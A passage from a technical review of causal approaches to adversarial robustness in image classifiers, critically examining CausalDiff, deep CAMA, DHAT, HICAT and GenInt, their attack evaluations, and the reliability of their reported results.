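Adversarial training protects well against the attack it trained on and poorly against the other two. Analysis by synthesis shows nearly the opposite pattern. Its 8% accuracy is less surprising given that changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image an L2 distance of 8.4, far beyond what its guarantee covers. Rounding each pixel to black or white raises the accuracy to 77%, but rounding alone brings an ordinary network to 64%, so the generative model probably contributes little to that result.

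Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the search blocks the gradients most attacks need, which could make their model look more robust than it is. They tried to compensate by including attacks that need no gradients and one designed for their model. Many of the successful perturbations made the digit look like something between two classes. The method worked poorly on photographs, classifying only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly in a preliminary trial.

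### A variable for the manipulation

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the attacker's intervention its own place in the causal graph. In their model, deep CAMA, the class $Y$, a manipulable variable $M$ and the remaining causes $Z$ together produce the image:

$$p(x, y, z, m) = p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x \mid y, z, m).$$

For a handwritten digit, $M$ could be its position on the page and $Z$ the writer's style. Training on clean digits sets $do(M = 0)$. At test time, deep CAMA estimates $M$ from the image and compares how well each class explains the image. It can also fine-tune on unlabelled test images, adjusting only the parts of the network that handle $M$. If every test digit sits too high, those parts can learn the shift while the rest of the network, which encodes what a "3" looks like, stays fixed.

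An ordinary network trained on vertically shifted MNIST digits became worse at recognising horizontally shifted ones, but deep CAMA did not. Deep CAMA could also learn a vertical shift from 1% of the test images. Zhang, Zhang and Li also tested it on 1,000 synthetic data points from a known causal graph. It resisted shifts better than an ordinary network, even when they deliberately gave it a slightly wrong graph.

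Deep CAMA also withstood FGSM and PGD better than an ordinary network on MNIST, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 points. But Zhang, Zhang and Li appear to have created the attacked images before fine-tuning and then used all of them for it. An attacker who anticipated the fine-tuning might do better, and a defender would seldom have a whole test set attacked in the same way. For photographs, they used only two CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes and frogs, because generative classifiers of this type scored below 50% on the full ten-class task.

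The deep CAMA paper acknowledges that its design excludes gradient attacks, because these depend on the label and the network, while its $M$ depends on neither. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) also called the paper's causal aspect "somewhat decorative". *CausalDiff* reports that deep CAMA reaches 32.19% accuracy on clean images from the full CIFAR-10 dataset and 3.38% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

### The causal graph and the diffusion model

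CausalDiff, which Mingkun Zhang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, replaces the older generators with a diffusion model, which can produce convincing photographs. Its causal graph is

$$Y \leftarrow S \to X \leftarrow Z.$$

$S$ is the content, the factor that determines the label, such as the shape of a horse's ears and muzzle. $Z$ is the style, which includes everything else that affects the image, such as the coat colour and the background. $S$ had a different meaning in CausalAdv, where it was the style, and in the two-feature example, where it was the spurious feature.

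A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes an image with random noise $\epsilon$, in an amount set by a number $t$, to give $x_t$, and a network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. By removing predicted noise step by step, the trained network can turn pure noise into a new image. CausalDiff's network also receives $s$ and $z$, which an encoder computes from the original image. If $h$ is the output of a layer, the two factors change it to

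$$z_{\text{scale}} \cdot h + s_{\text{shift}}.$$

The idea is that a shift can change what the image depicts, while rescaling only adjusts its style. But a scale near zero can switch a feature off, so the division is not strict.

### The causal information bottleneck

The training objective starts from $I(X, Y; S, Z)$, the information that the two factors share with the image and its label. Apart from a term that depends only on the data, which training can ignore, this equals

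$$I(Y; S) + I(X; S, Z) - I(S; Z).$$

The first term rewards an $S$ that predicts the label, the second rewards factors that describe the image fully, and the third penalises overlap between $S$ and $Z$. CausalDiff then subtracts $\lambda I(X; S, Z)$, the bottleneck, to discourage the factors from storing unimportant detail. None of these quantities is easy to compute, so the actual loss uses bounds and approximations:

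$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, s, z) - \epsilon\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(s, y) + \eta\, I_{\text{CLUB}}(S; Z) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(s, z \mid x)\,\|\,q(s, z)\big).$$

The first term is the error in predicting the noise. The second is the usual loss for a classifier that takes only $s$ as input. For the third, a small network learns to predict $s$ from $z$, and the penalty measures how much better it predicts the $s$ of the same image than the $s$ of a random one. This network has much the same role as the opponent in an adversarial classifier. The fourth term keeps the factors close to a fixed normal distribution $q$. The weights $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are 1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.01. Training uses no attacked images and begins with a long phase on the first term alone.

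If the graph is right, $S$ and $Z$ are independent, so $I(S; Z)$ is zero and the identity holds without that term. The third term therefore acts as a penalty on representations that violate the graph. When a confounder links cows to grass, this term penalises putting the cow's shape in $S$ and the grass in $Z$, because the two factors are then dependent. Moving the grass into $S$ removes the dependence and gives the classifier an extra clue, so two of the four terms favour treating grass as content. On Coloured MNIST, they would favour treating colour as content.

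CausalDiff learns from a single pool of labelled images, with no record of different environments that could reveal whether $S$ contains the background. The paper cites a theorem that $S$ and $Z$ are identifiable "under mild conditions", but their independence is a strong assumption for photographs. Its plots show that $S$ clusters by class while $Z$ has no visible relation to the class, but the loss rewards that pattern whether or not $S$ contains the background.

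### From an attacked image to a label

CausalDiff classifies an image in three stages. It first purifies the image, changing its pixels over five steps to raise the image's probability under the diffusion model. Each step adds a small, random amount of noise, then adjusts the pixels to reduce the model's error in predicting that noise. The model can predict the noise without $s$ and $z$ because training hides both factors 10% of the time.

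The second stage looks for the $s$ and $z$ that best explain the purified image. It starts from the encoder's estimates and takes ten gradient steps to reduce the error in predicting noise, this time with $s$ and $z$ supplied. The classifier then predicts the label from $s$ alone.

CausalDiff is slow, taking 4.97 seconds per image on an A6000 graphics card, compared with 2.22 for DiffPure, an earlier diffusion defence, and 0.011 for an ordinary WRN-70-16 network. The search for $s$ and $z$ takes most of that time. AutoAttack's Square Attack alone makes up to 5,000 attempts per image, which would take almost seven hours if run one at a time. This may be why the tests are small. The paper reports using 512 test images for traffic signs, and its CausalDiff scores on CIFAR-10 are all multiples of 1/512, which is consistent with a test set of the same size.

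### Results

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The StAdv attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Likelihood purification uses a step similar to CausalDiff's first stage, followed by an ordinary classifier. RDC, the strongest competitor, combines purification with a diffusion model that compares how well each label explains the image, but it does not separate content from style. The last two rows are CausalDiff with one stage removed.

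| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, total of 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (per-pixel budget) | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| DiffPure | 87.50 | 53.12 | 75.59 | 12.89 |
| Likelihood purification | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |
| CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 |
| CausalDiff, purification only | 83.20 | 74.61 | 75.59 | 82.23 |
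| CausalDiff, factor inference only | 91.21 | 69.14 | 84.96 | 91.21 |

CausalDiff has the highest accuracy under both versions of AutoAttack. At 8/255 it leads RDC by 7 points, despite using an older diffusion model. This lead is too large to be due to which 512 images were sampled.

CausalDiff's lead is less certain on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, it scored 56.25% under AutoAttack against 53.12% for RDC. If both figures come from 512 images, the difference is 16 images, which is about what chance could produce. CausalDiff's clean accuracy was also 15 points lower. On German traffic signs, it beat the best adversarially trained network by 80.86% to 74.78% at 8/255, but by only two images under a total budget of 0.5. It also recognised 86.13% of signs in artificial fog, against 78.13% for that network. Fog is a change of style rather than an attack, so this result is relevant to the other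 kind of robustness. However, it doesn't test reliance on a spurious correlation, because fog was not associated with any particular sign in training.

Some of the baseline results look wrong. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, *CausalDiff* reports 24.36% accuracy for CausalAdv-M and 8.76% for CausalAdv-T, while the original paper reported 51.56% and 54.09%. Differences in architecture or settings could explain a few points, but hardly gaps this large, so the comparison with other causal defences isn't informative.

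### What carries the robustness?

At 8/255, accuracy falls from 83.20% to 74.61% with purification alone and from 91.21% to 69.14% with factor inference alone. Factor inference does better against the smaller total budget of 0.5, losing only about 6 points. Under AutoAttack, the two stages together beat either one alone, so purification cannot fully explain CausalDiff's robustness.

Factor inference is distinct from causal separation, though, because it would still search for a good explanation of the image if $S$ and $Z$ overlapped. To isolate the effect of separation, the paper removed the penalty on overlap by setting $\eta$ to zero. Without purification, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was still 65.04%, compared with 69.14% for the best value of $\eta$, so most of the accuracy does not depend on the penalty. The difference is 21 images out of 512, which is less than one and a half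 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples, and picking the best $\eta$ favours the penalty.

A pilot study on artificial data supports the same conclusion. The researchers drew $s$ and $z$ independently, mixed them linearly into each data point, and let only $s$ determine the label. Under the strongest attack, a model with separate factors kept at least 71.8% accuracy, and a model with a single factor kept 61.4%. An ordinary classifier fell to zero at less than a fifth of that attack budget. Separating the factors improved robustness on this dataset, which was built to match the graph, but inferring hidden causes improved it far more.

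### Can the attacks be trusted?

Purification has often failed under close examination. Schott and colleagues objected in 2018 that it leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before, so an attacker only needs to find an input that the purifier turns into an image that fools the classifier. Diffusion models seemed to overcome this objection for a time, partly because calculating accurate gradients through their many steps took a lot of computation.

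To reduce the computation, testers used approximations such as BPDA, which runs the purifier normally but computes gradients as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this fails for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. CausalDiff's score of 88.48% under BPDA is therefore weak evidence of robustness. DiffPure scored 81.40% in the same test but 53.12% under AutoAttack.

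DiffPure's original evaluation used another approximation, the adjoint method. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether it was the best way to obtain full gradients. *ADBM* (2024) judged even the later, improved tests insufficient because they computed incomplete gradients or used too few steps or too few random samples. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that earlier work overestimated the gains from diffusion models. CausalDiff does better on this point because its pipeline has few enough steps for exact gradients, which the paper computes through purification, factor inference and classification.

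Randomness is the weaker point. Purification and factor inference both draw random noise, which raises the same doubt as in CiiV. Attackers usually respond by averaging gradients over many draws. The CausalDiff paper mentions such averaging, over 20 draws, only for the BPDA attack. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging can fail, and that testing each attacked image once understates the risk. If a random defence mislabels an image one time in ten, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) blames inaccurate gradients and single-purification tests for the apparent robustness of diffusion purification, which it says "collapses" once a test allows for randomness and resubmission.

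These studies examined purification in general, and CausalDiff's second stage might protect it where a plain purifier fails. But the paper's settings give some reason to doubt this. The second stage searches for $s$ in ten steps with a learning rate of 0.00001, so it moves $s$ by less than a thousandth of the largest gradient. On clean images, accuracy is 91.21% with the search and 91.99% with the encoder alone. Under AutoAttack, it is 69.14% with the search and 0.00% with the encoder alone. Either the gradients are large enough to move $s$ far, or the attack on the full pipeline missed perturbations that fool the encoder and that the search could not have corrected. Running images that fool the encoder through the full pipeline would show which explanation is right.

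The StAdv results raise a similar suspicion. The attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 2.93% but left the version with factor inference alone at exactly its clean accuracy. Against that version, the attack may have lacked usable gradients.

AutoAttack may not be the hardest test for a randomised defence either. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) attacked its own defence with full knowledge of the mechanism and found that accuracy was lowest under PGD averaged over random draws, not under AutoAttack. The CausalDiff paper does not report a result for this form of PGD with exact gradients through all three stages.

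## HICAT: separating object from background during adversarial training

CausalDiff divides an image into hidden factors, but nothing ensures that the background ends up in the style factor. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HICAT, which separates the object from the background in the image itself. HICAT treats the object as causal and the background as possibly spurious, and uses this distinction to correct the targets of adversarial training. It extends DHAT, an earlier method from the same group. Both methods rely on images altered to make the network more confident.

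### Perturbations that raise confidence

Reversing a pixel attack, so that it lowers the loss as far as possible, gives an inverse adversarial example,

$$\check x = x + \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon'} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

which the network classifies correctly with more confidence than the original. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, used the same sensitivity to design objects that vision systems recognise easily.

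Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, brought these images into adversarial training. The network may misclassify the clean images that serve as targets in TRADES, so their method, UIAT, uses inverse adversarial examples as targets instead. With $\hat x$ for the attacked image, its loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(\hat x), y\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\check x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\hat x)\big).$$

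UIAT limits the inverse perturbation to 4/255, shares one perturbation among all images of a class to save time, and, later in training, averages the targets over epochs. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it scored 49.11% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.88% for TRADES and 47.68% for adversarial training.

UIAT is close to the control experiment that CAFE lacks, because it pushes the target image towards its label without a causal estimator. A version with a separate perturbation for each image scored 48.33%, 0.65 points above adversarial training. CAFE gained more with the same architecture, but from a lower baseline, so the gains are hard to compare.

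### Does the extra confidence come from the background?

In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, which introduced DHAT, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) suspected that UIAT's inverse perturbation makes a model rely more on the background. They applied Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that most affect a class score, to photographs from ten ImageNet classes. As they strengthened the inverse perturbation, UIAT's heat maps overlapped more with the background. They overlapped with the foreground no more than the heat maps from ordinary adversarial training did.

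However, they defined the foreground as the region with high activation, not as the outline of the object. The result therefore shows that inverse perturbations spread attention to regions that mattered little before, but it does not show attention moving from the sheep to the grass, which is how the paper illustrates the result.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, give firmer evidence about backgrounds, though they did not test UIAT. They had workers outline the objects in about 26,000 photographs, then added noise to either the object or its surroundings. Adversarially trained ResNets were more sensitive to background noise, relative to object noise, than ordinary ResNets were. Results also varied by class, with ships and birds often harder to recognise when the noise was in the background than when it was on the object.

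### DHAT: subtracting the background in full

DHAT corrects the target by subtracting the background's contribution. It blacks out the pixels of $\check x$ where the heat map is above a threshold, which leaves a background image $\check x_B$. Let $\check z$ and $\check z_B$ be the network's logits for the two images, meaning its class scores before conversion to probabilities. The corrected target is

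$$\check z^* = \check z - \check z_B.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a cow on a meadow has logits of 5 for "cow" and 1 for "camel", and that the meadow alone has 2 and 0. Subtracting the meadow's logits leaves 3 and 1, so the target probability of "cow" falls from 98% to 88%. If a picture of a cow on a beach has logits of 4 and 2, and the beach alone has 0 and 2, subtraction leaves 4 and 0, and the probability rises from 88% to 98%. If the logits are a sum of evidence from the object and evidence from the background, subtraction correctly removes the background's contribution, which favors "cow" on the meadow and "camel" on the beach.

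A deep network does not necessarily add evidence this way. The background image may also contain evidence about the object. For example, a cow-shaped hole still shows the cow's outline.

DHAT adds a second loss that rewards logits pointing in a different direction from the background's. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Zhang, Weng and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 48.35% for UIAT, 49.47% with subtraction alone, 49.73% with the second loss alone and 50.25% with both. However, their retrained UIAT network was only 78.03% accurate on clean images, compared with the 85.01% that Dong and colleagues had reported. Compared with the original UIAT result, DHAT is 1.1 percentage points more accurate under attack but 5.7 points less accurate on clean images.

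### Backgrounds that help a robust model

Full subtraction assumes that the background is always harmful. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found a case where a spurious feature improves robustness to attack. They gave most CIFAR-10 images from five of the classes a slight red tint and most images from the other five a slight green one. A stronger link between tint and class raised accuracy under attack, as long as the test images kept the same link. This gain was up to four times as large as the gain on clean images.

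Their analysis of linear models suggests why. If the attacker has a total budget, each additional feature the model uses forces the attacker to divide that budget further. Under a per-pixel budget, the attacker can shift every feature by the full amount, so a spurious feature helps only if its signal is larger than that of the causal ones, as with the broad green of a meadow.

Background cues stop helping when the background no longer correlates with the object. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet photographs whose backgrounds had been replaced with ones from the same class or from random classes. Nine of ten networks trained against attacks with a limit on the total change to the image lost more accuracy from random-class backgrounds than ordinary networks did, as did five of ten trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel.

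Luo and colleagues looked for the same two effects across classes. They took 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and removed the backgrounds with SAM, a general-purpose model for outlining objects. Accuracy fell considerably in some classes and barely changed or even rose in others. Some of this variation must be chance, because accuracy measured on 50 images can easily vary by several points. Cut-out objects also look unusual, which could lower accuracy even if the backgrounds carried no useful information.

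### HICAT: a separate share for each image

HICAT subtracts only part of the background's logits, in a proportion chosen for each image.

1. A frozen network produces a Grad-CAM heat map. Pixels with a value of at least 0.5 count as the object, and the rest as background.
2. HICAT replaces the object with random noise to give $x'$. A second frozen classifier, the proxy, gives the probability of the correct class for the whole image, $p(y \mid x)$, and for the background alone, $p(y \mid x')$. The bias score compares them:

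$$s^+ = \max\big(0,\, p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\big), \qquad s^- = \max\big(0,\, p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)\big),$$

$$b(x) = \frac{s^+ - s^-}{s^+ + s^- + \xi},$$

   where $\xi$ is a constant that keeps the division stable.

3. Computing $b$ at every training step would be slow, so a small network $g$ learns to predict it from the image. For CIFAR-10, it learns from 1,000 images before adversarial training starts and then stays fixed.
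4. The prediction sets the gate $w$, which determines how much of the background to subtract:

$$w(x) = \frac{1 - g(x)}{2}, \qquad \check z^* = \check z - w(x)\,\check z_B.$$

5. The classifier trains on the sum of three losses. With $\hat z$ for the logits of the attacked image, they are

$$L_{\text{AT}}(\hat z, y) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\check z^*)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(\hat z)\big) - \big(1 - |g(x)|\big)\,\Big\|\check z - \frac{\check z \cdot \check z_B}{\|\check z_B\|^2}\,\check z_B\Big\|.$$

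As in adversarial training, the opponent controls only the pixels of $\hat x$. The middle term, the consistency loss, pulls the prediction on the attacked image towards the corrected target. The last term, the orthogonality loss, measures the component of $\check z$ orthogonal to the background's logits and trains the network to enlarge it.

In the meadow example, the logits are (5, 1) for the picture and (2, 0) for the background, so the part of the picture's logits at right angles to the background's is (0, 1), which contains only the score for "camel". The loss falls as that score moves away from zero in either direction. A network can also reduce the loss by multiplying all its logits by the same number, without relying any less on the background. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric argument holds only when the overall size of the logits is controlled, and they expect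 the other losses to guide this one.

### What the bias score measures

One of $s^+$ and $s^-$ is always zero, so the score depends almost entirely on which of the two probabilities is larger. The table shows the score for four hypothetical images, with $\xi = 0.01$ and a perfect estimator, $g = b$.

| Picture | Confidence, whole image | Confidence, background alone | Score $b$ | Share subtracted $w$ |
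|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a meadow | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Half-hidden cow on a meadow | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.95 | 0.98 |
| Distant cow on a meadow | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Cow on a beach | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

A positive score means only that the proxy is more confident with the object in the picture than without it. Luo and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the background is "supportive or neutral", but the cow on the beach has the same score as the first cow on the meadow, although the beach is evidence against "cow". HICAT therefore leaves the beach's influence in the target, while DHAT would have removed it. HICAT subtracts the background in full only when the proxy identifies the class better from the background alone than from the whole picture.

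Testing whether a background helps requires comparing the whole picture with the object alone. Luo and colleagues did this for the ImageNet classes, but the score uses the opposite comparison. The score also discards most of the size of the effect, since the distant cow gets nearly the same treatment as the first one even though the distant cow's background is almost sufficient on its own. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues define a score for each image that keeps more of this information. If noise in the background leaves a confidence of 0.62 and noise on the object leaves 0.58, their score is 0.05. If the confidences are 0.8 and 0.4, it is 0.5.

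A further problem for the causal interpretation is that HICAT keeps some spurious features by design. In one of its example pictures, keeping the snowy background makes the method more confident that the object is a snowplough. Snow makes a snowplough more likely, but it does not make a vehicle a snowplough. Keeping such features can be sensible if backgrounds will change only moderately, as in the two-feature example with a limited shift. But unlike anchor regression, HICAT has a single pool of images and cannot identify which backgrounds will stay reliable.

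The estimator's output has a reported correlation of 0.89 with $b$ and a mean squared error of 0.035. The mean squared error of any estimator is at least $1 - r^2$ times the variance of the quantity it predicts, where $r$ is the correlation between the two, so the variance of $b$ is at most about 0.17. If nearly all scores are close to $+1$ or $-1$, as the formula implies, fewer than 5% of the images can have the rarer sign. That sign is presumably negative, because a trained classifier is usually more confident when the object is visible.

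HICAT would then subtract almost nothing from more than 95% of the images, and the orthogonality loss would be weak on all of them. Most of its training would resemble UIAT, so HICAT's 2.4-point lead over UIAT is hard to explain. Either the few images with negative scores have a large effect, or the scores are less extreme in practice than the formula implies.

### Results

The table gives results for WRN-28-10 in per cent. The AutoAttack budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus that on the test images. CFA adjusts adversarial training for each class, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues combined it with DHAT.

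| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-10: gap | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: AutoAttack | ImageNet: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.94 | 52.17 | 7.92 | 62.64 | 40.18 | 14.68 |
| DHAT | 83.95 | 53.10 | 3.51 | 65.90 | 41.70 | 9.53 |
| DHAT + CFA | 84.49 | 54.05 | 6.33 | 66.26 | 42.45 | 11.64 |
| HICAT | 85.92 | 54.56 | 2.86 | 67.12 | 42.85 | 8.72 |

HICAT leads DHAT by 1.46 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and by 1.15 on ImageNet, with higher clean accuracy on both. Its lead shrinks to 0.51 and 0.40 points when DHAT is combined with CFA, a combination the HICAT paper leaves out. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, an older architecture, that combination scores 47.83%, compared with 47.03% for HICAT.

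The gap measures overfitting, although Zhang, Weng and colleagues treat it as a measure of reliance on spurious features. Relying on grass to recognise cows helps equally on training and test images from the same source, so it does not widen the gap. The comparison between the two methods is also uncertain, because DHAT's gap of 3.51 is the difference between its AutoAttack scores on the training and test images, while Luo and colleagues say they normally use PGD.

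The most relevant ablation changes how HICAT sets its weights. On CIFAR-10, HICAT reached 52.99% accuracy under AutoAttack when every image had a score of zero, which means it always subtracted half of the background's logits. Accuracy was 53.73% with the average score of each class and 54.56% with a separate score for each image. With the fixed score, HICAT was no better than DHAT, so the gain seems to come from varying the weights.

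The comparison with a fixed gate of one half does not show that the weights identify helpful backgrounds. If most images have a gate near zero, the fixed gate subtracts far more on average than HICAT does. Shuffling the scores among the images would be a fairer control, because it would keep their distribution but break their link to the content.

Better masks help both methods, but they help DHAT more. With SAM outlines instead of heat maps, DHAT reached 56.38% under AutoAttack and HICAT 56.10%, although HICAT kept a lead of 1.8 points on clean images. DHAT may gain more because the gate mainly compensates for poor masks. If a heat map assigns the cow's legs to the background, full subtraction removes evidence about the cow, and partial subtraction removes less of it.

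### How reliable are these figures?

Luo and colleagues report one figure for each setting and no variation over repeated runs, but their ablation with ResNet-18 gives a rough indication of the noise. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.21% to 48.70% when they switched on the estimator without either of the losses that use it. If the formulas describe the whole method, the estimator alone should have no effect, so the rise of about half a point is due to chance.

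Some of the tables also contain patterns that separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce. The complete HICAT network in the ResNet-18 ablation has the same clean, PGD and AutoAttack accuracy as the complete DHAT network in the earlier paper, to two decimal places (79.28%, 57.21% and 50.25%). On CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack scores of MART, UIAT, DHAT and HICAT rise in steps of 1.50, 0.93 and 1.46 points, and they rise by exactly the same steps on MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers). In the DHAT paper's test with extra generated images, all seven methods gain exactly 2.50 points on CIFAR-10 when WRN-28-10 replaces ResNet-18. Mistakes in preparing the tables might explain these patterns, but the reported gains need independent replication before they can count as strong evidence.

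The lack of an adaptive attack matters less here than for CausalDiff. Like CAFE, HICAT changes only the training, so AutoAttack is a suitable test of the finished network. Luo and colleagues also ran attacks for up to 500 steps, and HICAT remained more robust than the methods they compared it with. An attack confined to background pixels would be a better test of the mechanism. If HICAT relies less on the background than UIAT does, such an attack should harm it less.

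Neither paper tests its networks on objects with changed backgrounds. The closest test uses ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur or weather effects, where HICAT scored 30.85% against transferred AutoAttack perturbations and DHAT scored 30.43%. As Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi note, these corruptions affect both object and background and leave the correlation between them intact, as when artificial snow is added to a photograph of a cow in a meadow. Pasting the test objects onto backgrounds from other classes would show whether HICAT reduces reliance on the background, and training on such pictures would be a more direct way to reduce it.

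## Changed backgrounds and pixel attacks: does one kind of robustness bring the other?

Pasting a cow onto a beach directly intervenes on the background, so testing networks trained on such pictures could show whether ignoring backgrounds also protects against pixel attacks. But researchers who edit training images this way have mostly tested their networks on new backgrounds, viewpoints or weather, and their main experiments include no pixel attacks. There is more evidence on the reverse question of how well adversarially trained networks perform on new backgrounds.

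### Steering an image generator

Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, used an image generator to make the edits. They first estimated how well viewpoint and background predict the class of an ImageNet image. They trained a network to recover known changes of viewpoint and background from generated images, ran it on real photographs, and predicted the class from its output alone. The predictions were up to eight times better than chance. They call this a lower bound because the generator captures only some nuisance factors. The estimate could also be too high, since the network's output for viewpoint may reflect the shape of the object.

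The GenInt method is based on a causal graph in which an unseen confounder affects both the nuisance factors and the label. It uses BigGAN, a generator that turns random numbers and a class name into a picture. Shifting BigGAN's internal features along one of the directions in which they vary most changes the viewpoint or the background in much the same way for every class. GenInt shifts them a random distance along one of the top 60 such directions, using the same random procedure for cows as for camels. This weakens the link between class and background but may not remove it, because a generated cow probably still starts out on grass.

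The network trains on both the original photographs and the generated pictures. A second version also transfers the look of the generated pictures to real photographs. The table shows accuracy on ObjectNet and error on ImageNet-C. ObjectNet is a collection of household objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-C error is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. The networks tested on ObjectNet also trained on rotated and recoloured images.

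| Training images | ObjectNet accuracy (%): ResNet-18 / ResNet-152 | ImageNet-C error: ResNet-18 / ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 24.4 / 37.4 | 87.2 / 69.3 |
| With unsteered generated images | 23.7 / 36.4 | 86.5 / 69.0 |
| GenInt | 25.7 / 39.2 | 74.7 / 61.7 |
| GenInt with transfer | 27.0 / 39.4 | – |

Mao and colleagues report that accuracy on ObjectNet rose from a published 30.0% to 39.4%. Most of that gain came from the ordinary rotation and recolouring, which reached 37.4% without any generated images. Steering the generated images seems to matter, since unsteered ones lowered accuracy slightly. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the ImageNet classes, the version with transfer gained about one point with ResNet-18 and less than half a point with ResNet-152.

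The gains on ImageNet-C are larger but provide little evidence about backgrounds, because the corruptions leave each object on its original background. With ResNet-18, the error fell from 89.5 to 67.0 under random noise and from 85.5 to 59.8 under pixelation, but only from 80.0 to 77.5 in fog. Perhaps the generated images lack some of the fine detail of real photographs, so the network learns to rely less on that detail. That could also help against pixel attacks, though resistance to random noise is much easier to achieve than resistance to perturbations chosen by an attacker.

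GenInt also comes with a theorem about the causal effect of the image on the label. For a steering intervention $z$,

$$P(x, y \mid z) \;\le\; P(y \mid do(x)) \;\le\; P(x, y \mid z) + 1 - P(x \mid z).$$

The interval has a width of $1 - P(x \mid z)$, so Mao and colleagues choose the settings that make real photographs most probable under the steered generator. But any particular photograph has a tiny probability. Their best setting has a log-probability of $-5.162$, which, taken at face value, gives a width of 0.994, so the bound allows almost any causal effect between 0 and 1. Still, a network trained only on images steered with the chosen settings reached 45.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 42.7% for the best unsteered set. Greater variety in the images would explain this gain just as well as a tighter bound would.

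In a follow-up from the same group, *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022) do not use the generator. They show that $P(y \mid do(x))$ stays the same when a new domain changes how images arise, as long as people label them in the same way, whereas $P(y \mid x)$ does not. They also prove that images and labels alone do not determine $P(y \mid do(x))$, so they add assumptions. Their network receives a representation of the photograph to be classified together with a second photograph, and they assume that it takes the causal features from the first and the spurious ones from the second. Averaging over many second photographs then cancels the effect of the spurious features. They report gains on changed domains of up to 25% on Waterbirds and 40% on coloured digits, which depend on the network using the two photographs as assumed.

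### Cutting out the object

If someone has marked where the object is, a generator is not essential. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, edit real photographs in two ways. They keep the cow, replace its surroundings and keep the label. They also remove the cow, fill the gap to match the surroundings, and add the loss

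$$-\log\big(1 - p(\text{cow})\big),$$

which trains the network not to answer "cow" when only the meadow is left. For these counterfactual images they cut out a rectangle, because the outline of the object would reveal the class, as it can in DHAT's background images.

On Waterbirds, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose from 76.1% to 80.7% when the edits changed the surroundings, to 85.6% when they removed the birds, and to 89.6% with both kinds of edit. Accuracy on matching backgrounds fell from 98.4% to 94.8%. The effect was much smaller on Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images. At new locations, the AUROC rose from 70.2 to 72.3 with both kinds of edit, and results varied by one to two points between runs. New locations differ in background but also in light and camera, which the edits probably do not cover.

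Chang and colleagues also checked whether networks whose heat maps focus on the object handle new backgrounds better. The correlation was moderate on ImageNet-9 with mismatched backgrounds ($R^2 = 0.4$) and almost absent on mismatched Waterbirds ($R^2 = 0.08$). Strongly penalizing sensitivity to the background gave the best heat maps on Waterbirds but lowered accuracy on mismatched backgrounds to 72.4%. Heat maps, which are used to support the causal explanations of both GenInt and DHAT, are therefore weak evidence that a network ignores backgrounds.

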